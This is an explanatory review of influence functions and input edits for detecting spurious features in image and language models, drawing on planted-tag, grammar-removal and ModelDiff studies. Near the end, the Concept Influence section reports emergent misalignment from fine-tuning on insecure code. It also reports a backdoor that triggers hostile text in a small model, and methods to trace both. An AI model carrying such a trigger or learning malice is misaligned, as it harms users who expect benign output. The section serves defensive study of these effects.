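For an archive of 100,000 X-rays, leave-one-out retraining takes 100,000 training runs, or more if runs are repeated to average out chance. Those runs measure the effect of every X-ray on the model's outputs for any number of patients. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC needs one derivative calculation per output, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training the model. Explaining the outputs for 200 patients would therefore take about as much compute as 200 training runs, but each calculation covers all 100,000 X-rays and can predict the effect of removing any set of them.

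The original influence formula takes much less computation because it needs no new training. This makes it practical for listing training examples to investigate, even though it often predicts the effect of retraining poorly. If the list leads a researcher to suspect one group, such as all the X-rays with a certain tag, the researcher can measure that group's effect directly by training a new model without it, either once or a few times with different random starting points. This takes about as much computation as using MAGIC on a few patients.

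## Experiments with a planted or removed feature

Retraining can show whether an influential X-ray affected an output. An analyst looking for a spurious feature also needs to know whether the top-ranked X-rays reveal the feature the model relies on. To check this, researchers must already know which features a model relies on. They can plant a feature in the training data and confirm that the model relies on it, or remove every example of a feature and confirm that the model no longer learns it.

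### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted features in three sets of images. The largest had 12,282 training X-rays of hands, which a model sorted into five stages of growth, from infancy to after puberty. The other two were X-rays of knees, graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted feature was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The researchers paired each feature with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

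A model might ignore a planted feature, so the researchers tested whether the model relied on it. They added the feature to images without it and measured how often the model switched to the associated class. They call this fraction the spurious score. "Spurious" models scored above 0.85, and "normal" models scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

The spurious score comes from repeating a controlled edit over many inputs. Adebayo and colleagues therefore use an input experiment as the ground truth for judging influence functions. Anyone who already suspects the tag can confirm it without influence functions, by pasting the tag onto some images. Influence functions would be more useful to someone who doesn't suspect the tag.

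The experiment covers only clear cases, because it leaves out models with scores between 0.1 and 0.85. In real data, a feature can also be far from a perfect predictor, as the hospital tag was in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues. About two thirds of the X-rays from the hospital with many cases had no pneumonia label. The results might differ for a model that relies on a feature only partly.

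### Influence rankings for known and unknown features

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on the tag can pick a tagged X-ray and look at the training images that most influenced the model's output for it, but one who doesn't may look only at untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues tested both situations. For a known feature, they examined the spurious model's explanations of images that contained the feature. For an unknown feature, they compared the spurious and normal models' explanations of images without it. If the two models' explanations look the same, they don't alert the analyst to the problem.

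To compare influence rankings, they calculated the share of top-ranked training images in the test image's true class. They then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which estimates how likely two sets of numbers from the same distribution are to differ this much.

When the feature was known, the rankings reflected the model's reliance on it. For the tag, the stripes and the blur, more of the top training images contained the feature when the model was spurious than when it was normal. When the feature was unknown, the test showed no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise analysts to calculate influence for a test input that contains the feature they suspect.

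The two-weight hospital model shows why the choice of input matters. For the patient with clear lungs and a misleading tag, each tag-only example had a score of −0.156, the most negative in the ranking. For a patient with clear lungs and no tag (−1, 0), each tag-only example scores only −0.0625. The examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also score −0.0625, and (1, 0) has the largest score at 0.25. An analyst who saw only this second ranking would have no reason to single out the tag, even though the model's weight on it is still 0.75.

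Counting classes is a crude way to compare rankings. The tag appears only on pre-puberty images, so a ranking full of tagged images is also full of pre-puberty images. For a tagged pre-puberty X-ray, the spurious model appears to draw on the right class even though it is responding to the tag. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can give "illusory confidence" in a spurious model. The measure could also miss a difference on untagged images if the top images changed but their classes did not. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the rankings are the same.

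Because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each network's outputs and calculated the influence scores on that model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. The linear model meets the formula's assumptions much better, but it may not have copied everything the network learned about the planted feature.

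### How saliency maps compare

Adebayo and colleagues also tested four saliency map methods. They scored how similar two maps looked, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. A perfect map of a spurious model would highlight only the planted feature. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
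|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and perfect map, images with the feature | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models, images without the feature | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, images with the feature | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image but largely missed the blur. They also often highlighted the tag for normal models, whose output it hardly affected. These models' maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the perfect map. Shah and colleagues found the same problem with the meaningless square in their two-block images.

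For untagged images, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 between the spurious and normal models' maps. These are weak by the researchers' own standard, so the maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. This is reasonable, because an analyst normally has no normal model for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't necessarily indicate a tag. But the conclusion leaves open whether the maps contain information that a better method could use.

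### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different types of explanation. To check the measures, they created a saliency method that returned pure noise. It scored 0.965 on the measure for known features, close to an ideal method's 1.000.

They replaced the similarity measures with a prediction task. In images of simple computer-drawn shapes, they planted a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each feature, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier on 70 models from each group to tell from an explanation which group a model belonged to, and tested it on the other 30 from each. The table gives the classifier's accuracy; guessing would give 0.5.

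| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 |
| Saliency map | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 |

Influential examples were the most informative for all three features. Even for images that lacked the feature and belonged to a class not associated with it, they gave accuracies of 0.860, 0.829 and 0.707, compared with 0.590, 0.689 and 0.610 for saliency maps. Influence rankings may therefore contain information about unknown features, despite the failure that Adebayo and colleagues found for such features.

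That trace is much harder for an analyst to use. The researchers trained the classifier on explanations from 140 models they had already sorted into the right groups, whereas a hospital has one model and doesn't know its group. The classifier also doesn't identify the feature. Cardozo and colleagues say the information is often in a form people can't perceive, and suggest developing methods to extract it.

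One such method maps which parts of an influential training image account for its influence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a red patch in the training photographs served as a shortcut for telling sheep from cows, and the trained model often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one of these mistakes, the most influential training image was a photograph of a sheep, and the map showed that its influence came largely from the red patch. A saliency map of the test image could not have shown this, because the test image had no patch.

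Here, tracing a prediction to the training data can reveal a feature missing from the input. It helps that the missing patch caused a mistake, which gave the analyst a prediction to investigate. Adebayo and colleagues instead compared models on images without the feature in general, many of which may have been easy to classify without it. However, the researchers who used the red patch had planted it themselves, so they knew what to look for in the map.

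### Turning an unknown feature into a known one

Another approach is to list candidate features first and then test each one. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for programs that classify text. It defines a spurious correlation as an attribute a and a label y for which

P(label is y, given that the text has a) ≠ P(label is y)

A trained model may use only some of the attributes that meet this condition, so the method is to search the data for all such attributes first and then test whether the model relies on them. The definition also covers legitimate evidence, such as the word "excellent" in a film review.

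Finding candidate features in images is harder. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it didn't work well for the stripes or for the blurred background, which has no outline to cut around.

### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants to see what people do with explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious features.

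Participants saw a saliency map, a ranking of influential training images, concept scores from a method called TCAV, or only the model's predictions. To test a concept such as the tag with TCAV, a researcher collects images that contain it and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. The score reflects whether moving in that direction raises the output for a given class. As with a controlled edit, the researcher has to name the concept in advance.

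The table gives the median ratings. If an explanation works, people should rate the spurious model low and the normal one high.

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

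Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the methods. With a warning, they rejected it only if they saw concept scores, and even then the median was 2 rather than 1.

Among participants who weren't warned, influential training images lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, but they lowered the rating of the normal model by the same amount. The images seem to have made people more cautious about both models without helping them tell the two apart. A warning alone didn't help either. Participants who were warned but saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating of 4.

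These participants judged explanations that someone else had prepared. They could not paste a tag onto a photograph and watch the prediction change, so the study doesn't compare influence rankings with controlled edits. Participants who had been warned might have done much better if they could have edited the photographs, but the others would still have had to think of the tag.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

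Planting works well for a tag, but a language model learns thousands of features from ordinary text. To study such features, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, in *Under the Influence*, removed the sentences that contained a feature, trained a new model on the rest, and checked what the new model could no longer do. They then tested whether influence functions, applied to a model trained on all the text, would find the removed sentences.

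The features were four grammatical patterns and many facts. These are things a language model should learn, such as that "The boy hurt himself" is correct, so none of them is spurious. The study tests whether influence functions can find the training data behind a known feature. An analyst would need them to do the same for a spurious feature.

For grammar, the researchers trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of freely licensed text. For facts, they also used 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. They tested grammar with minimal pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. A model passed the test for a fact if it ranked the correct answer first in all three wordings. They included only facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten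 training sentences.

The table compares the largest models before and after the removal. "Lost" counts the items that the full model got right and the new model got wrong, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Feature | Full model | After removal | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
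| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, freely licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the four patterns and almost 0% on the facts. After the removal, accuracy on three of the patterns was close to 50% or below it, so the models had learned these patterns largely from the removed sentences. Accuracy on the fourth, "There are few cars", stayed higher, perhaps because the search for relevant sentences missed some. In a hand-checked sample, the search found 78% of the sentences with this pattern. For "Which girls ran?", it found only 62%, and 38% of the sentences it selected didn't have the pattern.

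Removing facts from the training text had a surprisingly small effect, even though the researchers removed every sentence that contained both names in a fact. They also removed sentences that contained only one of the names if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times. They kept sentences that contained only a more common name, such as France, because removing them would have changed the training text too much.

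Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions only on the lost items, where removing the sentences appears to have made the difference. The gained items make that less certain. The researchers suggest that some gains come from removing competitors. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for instance, the model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains may be due to chance, since the two models went through their training text in different orders and the researchers trained each one only once. If chance caused all the gains, it probably caused about as many losses. About 158 of the 261 lost Wikipedia facts would then be unrelated to the removed sentences, and an influence function could not be expected to find those sentences. This problem hardly affects "There are few cars" or "I'm not playing anymore", which had one gain each.

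### The influence contrast

To isolate the grammar, the researchers subtracted each training example's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. They call this difference the influence contrast.

For example, a training sentence about an injured boy might score 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while "The king blamed himself" might score 0.12 and 0.02. The sentence about the boy ranks higher if only the score for the correct sentence counts, but "The king blamed himself" ranks higher if the score for the incorrect sentence is subtracted, because the difference is 0.10 rather than 0.01.

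The same subtraction works for the hospital tag. In the two-weight model, adding the tag to the patient with clear lungs changes the output by the weight on the tag. An example's score for the tagged version minus its score for the untagged version therefore predicts how removing the example would change that weight.

| Training example | Score with tag | Score without tag | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
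| Each copy of (0, 1) | −0.156 | −0.063 | −0.094 |
| (1, 0) | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1) | −0.031 | −0.063 | 0.031 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.031 | −0.063 | 0.031 |

Only the tag-only examples have a negative contrast, so only their removal should reduce the weight on the tag. Retraining confirms the predicted directions of the changes but not their sizes. Removing one tag-only example lowers the weight from 0.75 to 0.6, and removing any other example raises it.

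Researchers can use the contrast only if they know which feature to vary and, for language models, which sentence is correct. An analyst who has a puzzling output but no minimal pair will probably get worse results for patterns such as reflexives, where the subtraction was essential.

### What was in the top ten

For each lost item, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked about five million training sentences by their contrast and counted how many of the top ten contained the feature. They compared three versions of the influence calculation. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the gradients themselves. K-FAC, a simpler method related to EKFAC, approximates the curvature more accurately.

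| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on every pattern. For "Which girls ran?", it found more than three times as many relevant sentences as TrackStar. TrackStar did best on facts, but the share reached at most 35% with the freely licensed text and 26% with Wikipedia.

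For comparison, the researchers ranked the same sentences by BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% for "The boy hurt himself", but this test was easy for it. The two sentences in the pair differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the subtraction leaves a search for "himself". The researchers had also used a list of word forms to decide which sentences contained a reflexive, so nearly any sentence with "himself" counted as correct.

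Word matching did worse than influence functions on "I'm not playing anymore". Subtracting the incorrect sentence, "I'm playing anymore", leaves only "not" to search for, which mostly finds sentences without "anymore". Still, a researcher who can name a word that marks the feature may do better with a text search. Influence functions are more useful when no single word identifies the feature.

Even the correct results may be largely due to shared words. For "The boy hurt himself", 96.3% of the relevant sentences that K-FAC found contained the same pronoun. For "I'm not playing anymore", 79.0% contained the same word or phrase, and 17.4% contained a related one, such as "ever" instead of "anymore". The sentences with related words are better evidence that the ranking reflects the grammatical pattern.

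The percentages also depend on how the researchers decided whether a model had learned an item. They compared the total probability of each sentence, which favors shorter sentences. When they adjusted for length, the share for "The boy hurt himself" rose from 30.3% to 46.2%, and the share for "I'm not playing anymore" fell from 50.9% to 27.5%. The second change is weak evidence because only eight test items remained. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

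### Whether the other sentences are relevant

Most of the top ten sentences for reflexives and facts did not contain the feature. Sindlinger and colleagues argue that most of these were still indirectly relevant. They identified kinds of partial evidence by hand, then counted them automatically. For "I'm not playing anymore", for instance, partial evidence might be a sentence with a negation but no word like "anymore".

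Among the top ten sentences for facts, a few contained neither name but used the right wording, such as "capital of". The 66% that mentioned only one of the two names may have helped by making that name more likely as an answer. If so, a ranking full of sentences about Paris accurately shows how a small model arrives at "Paris".

That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Sindlinger and colleagues identified the kinds of partial evidence after looking at the results, and almost any sentence has something in common with the test sentence. To find out whether "the boy hurt his knee" helps a model learn "himself", they would have to remove sentences of this kind and retrain. They cite earlier experiments with conflicting results about indirect evidence. In two of them, models still learned grammatical patterns after researchers removed the direct examples. In another,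 by Oba and colleagues, models learned how to use made-up words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

If the indirect sentences had no effect, most of the top results that influence functions give for facts would be wrong. The rankings could be right if the sentences helped, but an analyst might still not know which feature mattered.

The low percentages could also be specific to these models, which all used the 2019 GPT-2 language model architecture and had at most 356 million parameters. The researchers trained each model once, although influence scores can vary between training runs. They expect patterns that depend on a few fixed words, such as "There are few cars", to give similar results in larger models. For reflexives, the share of relevant sentences was higher in the models with less training text, and the larger models drew more on sentences with related grammar. If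 these trends continue, an analyst of a larger model would find fewer sentences with "himself" among the most influential ones and would have to recognize related grammar in sentences that look quite different.

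## Studies that combine input edits with training-data tracing

An analyst can use a ranking of influential training examples to guess which features a model relies on, then test the guess with controlled edits to the input. Researchers have combined the two kinds of method in studies of film reviews, photographs and chatbots.

### Ratings in film reviews

A program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative should rely on the reviewer's words, but some reviews also contain a rating such as 8/10. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a rating. They changed only the ratings, in three ways.

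| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove it | 9% |
| Invert it by subtracting it from 10 | 34% |
| Replace it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

The model clearly relies on the rating, but the size of the effect depends on the edit. When the rating is removed, the rest of the review usually still points to the same answer. Inverting the rating makes it contradict the text, and the prediction then changes in about a third of the reviews. A researcher who had only removed ratings could easily have dismissed the problem. A control edit, such as changing the film's running time, would show how many of the changed predictions come from altering any number.

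### Highlighting words in influential reviews

A saliency map highlights words in the test review, while an influence ranking returns whole training reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the two methods by calculating how fast a training review's influence score changes as each of its words changes. BERT represents a word as a list of numbers, so they calculate this rate for each number and average the rates. Koh and Liang used a similar calculation to identify the child marker in their hospital data.

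The researchers present the results in three ways:

- A heat map colors the words of the most and least influential training reviews.
- A count takes the highest-scoring word from each of these reviews and lists the words that come up most often.
- A simple classifier learns to tell the most influential reviews from the least influential by their words, and the analyst sees the words with the largest weights.

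Slopes can highlight the wrong feature. For a tag-only example in the two-weight hospital model, the influence score changes at a rate of 0.31 for the tag and 0.5 for the content. A heat map of these slopes would highlight the content, even though the lungs in that X-ray are unreadable and the content value is 0. The content slope is correct, but it describes how the score would change if the lungs showed faint signs of pneumonia. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives 0.31 for the tag and 0 for the content. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does this in a small linear example but uses plain slopes for photographs.

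Full influence functions would have taken too much computation, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues considered only BERT's last layer. They ranked training reviews either by relative influence, the rescaled score that Barshan and colleagues proposed, or by similarity, meaning their distance from the test review in the model's internal representation. They scored words by the gradient or by integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives the share of test reviews for which a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words.

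| Training reviews ranked by | No word scores | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (words from the test review) | – | 64% | 78% | – |
| Relative influence | 0% | 98% | 78% | 48% |
| Similarity | – | 84% | 53% | 99% |

The best result, 99%, doesn't involve influence functions. Relative influence with gradients is practically tied with it at 98%, a difference of one review out of 100. The 0% for relative influence alone makes it look worse than it is. Without word scores, every word in an influential review counts equally, so common words probably filled the top five. A person reading those reviews might still have noticed the ratings.

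No component was best in every combination. The classifier did best with similarity and worst with relative influence, and integrated gradients beat plain gradients on the test review but not on the training reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues could compare the combinations because they already knew about the ratings. An analyst looking for an unknown feature wouldn't know which list of words to trust, and might not have a set of test reviews that all contain the feature. The researchers call the need for a good test set the biggest caveat to their approach.

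### Word overlap, tweets and questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also trained BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI and tested it on 1,000 pairs from HANS. A saliency map of a HANS pair can't reveal reliance on word overlap, because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In ordinary training pairs, only some words appear in both sentences. They therefore checked whether the highest-scoring word in an influential training pair was one of the shared words.

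The highlighted word was shared in 71.6% and 80.9% of cases for the two combinations based on similarity, and in 37.9% and 39.5% for the two based on relative influence. The figure was 32.0% for relative influence alone and 16.7% for guessing, so highlighting words added little to relative influence. The higher figures for similarity may partly reflect which training pairs it selects. If it selects pairs that resemble the test pair, those pairs will have high overlap, so their words are more likely to be shared whether or not the model relies on overlap.

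The results for tweets are more useful, because the researchers didn't know in advance which features they would find. The model classified tweets as hate speech, offensive or harmless. The researchers saw nothing obvious when they read the influential training tweets. After setting aside a list of known hateful terms, they highlighted words in those tweets and found "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They tested these words, and others from the saliency maps, by replacing them with a blank. The table gives the share of predictions that flipped.

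| Word or mark | Flipped | Word or mark | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 33.3% | : | 11.1% |
| you | 13.6% | @ | 10.5% |
| the | 12.7% | ! | 7.6% |
| is | 12.5% | & | 7.1% |
| . | 12.1% | trash | 5.0% |

Blanking out a random word flipped only 1.8%, so the blank alone doesn't explain these flips. But "white" may not be spurious in every tweet, since "white trash" is an insult and removing one of its words changes the meaning. The punctuation marks are stronger evidence of a spurious feature. Three of them, the period, colon and ampersand, came from the saliency maps rather than the training tweets, so tracing the training data was not the only way to find such features.

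In a fourth data set, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. When it made a mistake on a question such as "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions often had the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded the test questions. Asking "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but 10% of the answers changed. Asking "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but only 23% of the answers changed. The model is therefore not following the meaning of the questions. However, the 77% of answers that stayed the same don't show that it relies on the form of the question, since a model that ignored the question and used only the passage would also keep its answer.

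### Nine students look for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then planted spurious words in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. In one task, the researchers added neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" to positive training reviews. The other two tasks used first names and pronouns. The planted words no longer predicted the label in the test reviews. Each student did all three tasks, with a different kind of explanation and ten reviews that the model had misclassified for each. The students could also type in new text and see the model's output.

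| Students saw | Planted words found | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had only whole training reviews to read. This fits the study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which influential images didn't help people tell a spurious model from a normal one. But with only nine students, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. Even with the best method, the students found fewer than half of the answers, although they knew that the spurious features were words. They tried the most inputs when they saw highlighted training words, so these explanations may have helped partly by giving them more to test.

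### Comparing two ways of training

Instead of explaining one model, researchers can ask how two training methods lead to reliance on different features. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, do this by comparing which training examples matter under each method. They don't use influence functions. They train many models on random halves of the data and use regression to predict the output for a test image from which examples each model saw:

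predicted output = sum of the weights of the training examples included

Each test image has a list of weights, one per training example, which Shah and colleagues call a datamodel. The weights resemble influence scores, but they come from retraining models, so they don't depend on the assumptions behind the influence formula. Estimating them takes a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues trained between 50,000 and 120,000 models for each training method, although in one of the three comparisons, 5,000 models gave weights similar to those from 50,000.

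They scale each list to length 1 and subtract from the first method's list a whatever part points in the same direction as the second method's list b:

difference = a − (a · b) × b

Suppose there are two training examples, with a = (0.8, 0.6) for the first method and b = (1, 0) for the second. The difference is the part of a that is perpendicular to b, which is (0, 0.6). The first example drops out because it matters to both methods, leaving the second, which matters only to the first method. Principal component analysis then finds patterns that recur in these differences across many test images. The researchers look at the images that fit a pattern best, guess what they have in common, and add that feature to other images.

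In one comparison, models were trained to classify photographs of 17 kinds of animals, with or without augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. One pattern picked out spider photographs that all had a web in the background, which was not true of randomly chosen spider photographs. The researchers guessed that augmentation had made models rely more on webs, so they laid a faint web over the test images. Another comparison used images of land birds and water birds to compare models with and without earlier training on ImageNet. A third used CIFAR-10 and varied the amount of randomness in the training steps. The table gives the average change in the probability of the class, in percentage points.

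| Feature added | Class | Models that responded more | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +11 (augmentation) | +1 (none) |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 (augmentation) | +2 (none) |
| Yellow patch | Land bird | +12 (no earlier training) | −4 (earlier training) |
| Human face | Land bird | +4 (earlier training) | −1 (no earlier training) |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 (less randomness) | +9 (more) |
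| Window-like rectangles | Truck | +7 (less randomness) | +2 (more) |

These figures average over all the test images and 500 models per method, so they are good evidence of general reliance. Some exact sizes are uncertain. For example, *ModelDiff* gives the increase for the spider web as 11, 13 and 15 points in different places. The edits only add features. Adding a web to a photograph of a bear shows that webs raise the probability of "spider", but it doesn't show how much a model depends on the web in a real photograph of a spider.

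Augmentation raised the models' accuracy from 81% to 89% while making them rely more on webs and polka dots, so higher accuracy doesn't rule out greater reliance on a spurious feature. *ModelDiff* also found much the same patterns using only images on which the two methods' predictions agreed, where comparing predictions could not have found any difference.

Shah and colleagues reject adversarial search for comparing training methods because it could always find an invisible change, with no clear meaning, that affects one set of models and not the other. They start from groups of real images, which makes it much more likely that the models encounter the proposed feature in practice.

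*ModelDiff* might not find a hospital's tag, because if both training methods produce models that rely on the tag in the same way, the subtraction removes the responsible training examples from the results. The method is best suited to a developer who has changed the training procedure and wants to know the side effects of that change.

### Tracing an internal concept

Long answers cause another difficulty for influence functions. The usual score measures influence on the probability of the whole answer, so a training example can rank highly by raising the probability of any part of it. *Concept Influence* gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When the researchers grouped the influential training text by topic, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and food, none of which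 explains the violence.

The remedy is to measure influence on one concept inside the model. The researchers first find a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, such as malice. If a is the model's activity for a test answer, the dot product v · a measures how strongly the concept is present. The new score is

(gradient of v · a with respect to the parameters) · H⁻¹g

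Only the first factor differs from the original formula. For the revenge question, the top groups of training text were now about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

In the two-weight hospital model, suppose the concept is the tag's contribution to the output, w₂ × tag. For a patient with a tag of 1, the gradient of this contribution is (0, 1), and each tag-only example scores −0.094. The influence contrast gives the same scores but requires a second version of the input. A language model has no separate weight for malice, so the result depends on how well the direction captures the concept.

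*Concept Influence* tests the rankings by retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of examples. Half of each set was ordinary, and the other half contained one type of harmful or wrong example: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or incorrect mathematics. Such training can make a model malicious on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another language model rated how "evil" the answers were, from 0 to 100.

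Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered this rating for all four data sets, and rankings based on the concept did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on the full set of insecure code produced a model with a rating of about 1, while training on a small, highly ranked part of it produced a rating about ten times as high. A small part of the data can therefore have an effect that is much weaker after training on the full set. These experiments show that the selected examples matter, but not which of their features is responsible. The effect of an insecure code example might come from the security flaw or from some other property of the text.

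Scoring 1,000 examples for their influence on a concept took 1,170 seconds, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. Neither figure includes the time to invert the Hessian. Two approximations are faster because they drop the Hessian and the parameter gradients. Vector Filter calculates v · a for the training example and took 57 seconds. Projection Difference also subtracts v · a for the answer the model would have given without the training, and took 142 seconds.

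The approximations work best when the training text resembles the behavior under study. A filter for malice finds malicious opinions, but it can miss incorrect arithmetic, which doesn't look malicious even though training on it can make a model malicious. On the arithmetic data set, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods.

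On a public collection of real conversations, however, Vector Filter did best. Training on the full collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8, so a developer who only wants to remove harmful text may not need an influence function. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

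All these experiments require someone to name the concept. The researchers tried to avoid this in a smaller test. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a certain trigger appeared, compared its internal features with those of the model before this training, and used the new features as the concepts. The resulting rankings separated training examples with the trigger from the others with a score of 0.946, where guessing would give about 0.5. This is encouraging for finding unknown features, but the method needs the model from before the unwanted training. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, far more than one would expect in most real data.

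### A procedure in three steps

Pezeshkpour and colleagues and *ModelDiff* propose features and test them by editing inputs. *Concept Influence* changes the training data and retrains, but doesn't edit inputs. Putting these parts together gives a procedure for finding a feature and testing where the reliance on it came from:

1. **Propose.** Find the training examples with the most influence on a suspicious output, and look for a feature they share.
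2. **Edit.** Change that feature in many inputs and record how the model's outputs change.
3. **Retrain.** Change the suspected training examples, train new models and repeat the same edits on them.

A feature shared by influential examples is worth testing, but the model may not rely on it. The examples may share several features, or may rank highly because they resemble the test input. Comparing them with random examples of the same class helps, as it did for the spiders with webs. A model may also rely on a feature that people miss when they inspect the influential examples. The researchers saw nothing unusual in the influential tweets, yet blanking out an exclamation mark flipped 7.6% of predictions.

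If the edits change outputs across many inputs, and control edits don't have a similar effect, the model relies on the feature. This holds even if the influence scores that suggested the feature were wrong, but it doesn't show that the model learned this reliance from the influential examples. If the edits have no effect, the model may not rely on the feature, or the edits may have been too weak. Before ruling out a feature, a researcher should try replacing it with contrary evidence as well as removing it, since inverting the film ratings flipped almost four times as many predictions as deleting them.

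*UNMASK* shows that input edits are necessary because the training data alone can't reveal which features a model relies on. It uses a language model and statistical tests, instead of influence functions, to propose features associated with a label. For MNLI, edits confirmed reliance on nine of ten proposed features in BERT, but only six in RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs. For film reviews, edits confirmed none, and retraining to reduce reliance on the proposed features brought no benefit.

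Deleting training examples before retraining removes everything else they contain along with the feature being tested. Changing only the feature is more specific, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* checks its maps this way, by masking parts of training images and retraining. The researcher can also add examples that break the association between the feature and the label. In the two-weight model, adding two patients with unreadable lungs, a tag of 1 and no pneumonia gives weights of 1 on the content and 0 on the tag. Erasing a tag of 1 then has no effect on the output, whereas before it lowered the output by 0.75.

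If the input edits have much less effect on models retrained after the suspected examples are changed, and an equally large change to random examples doesn't reduce the effect as much, the suspected examples helped create the reliance. Several training runs are needed to rule out chance. A change in the output that prompted the investigation isn't enough evidence, because another feature of the examples could have caused it.

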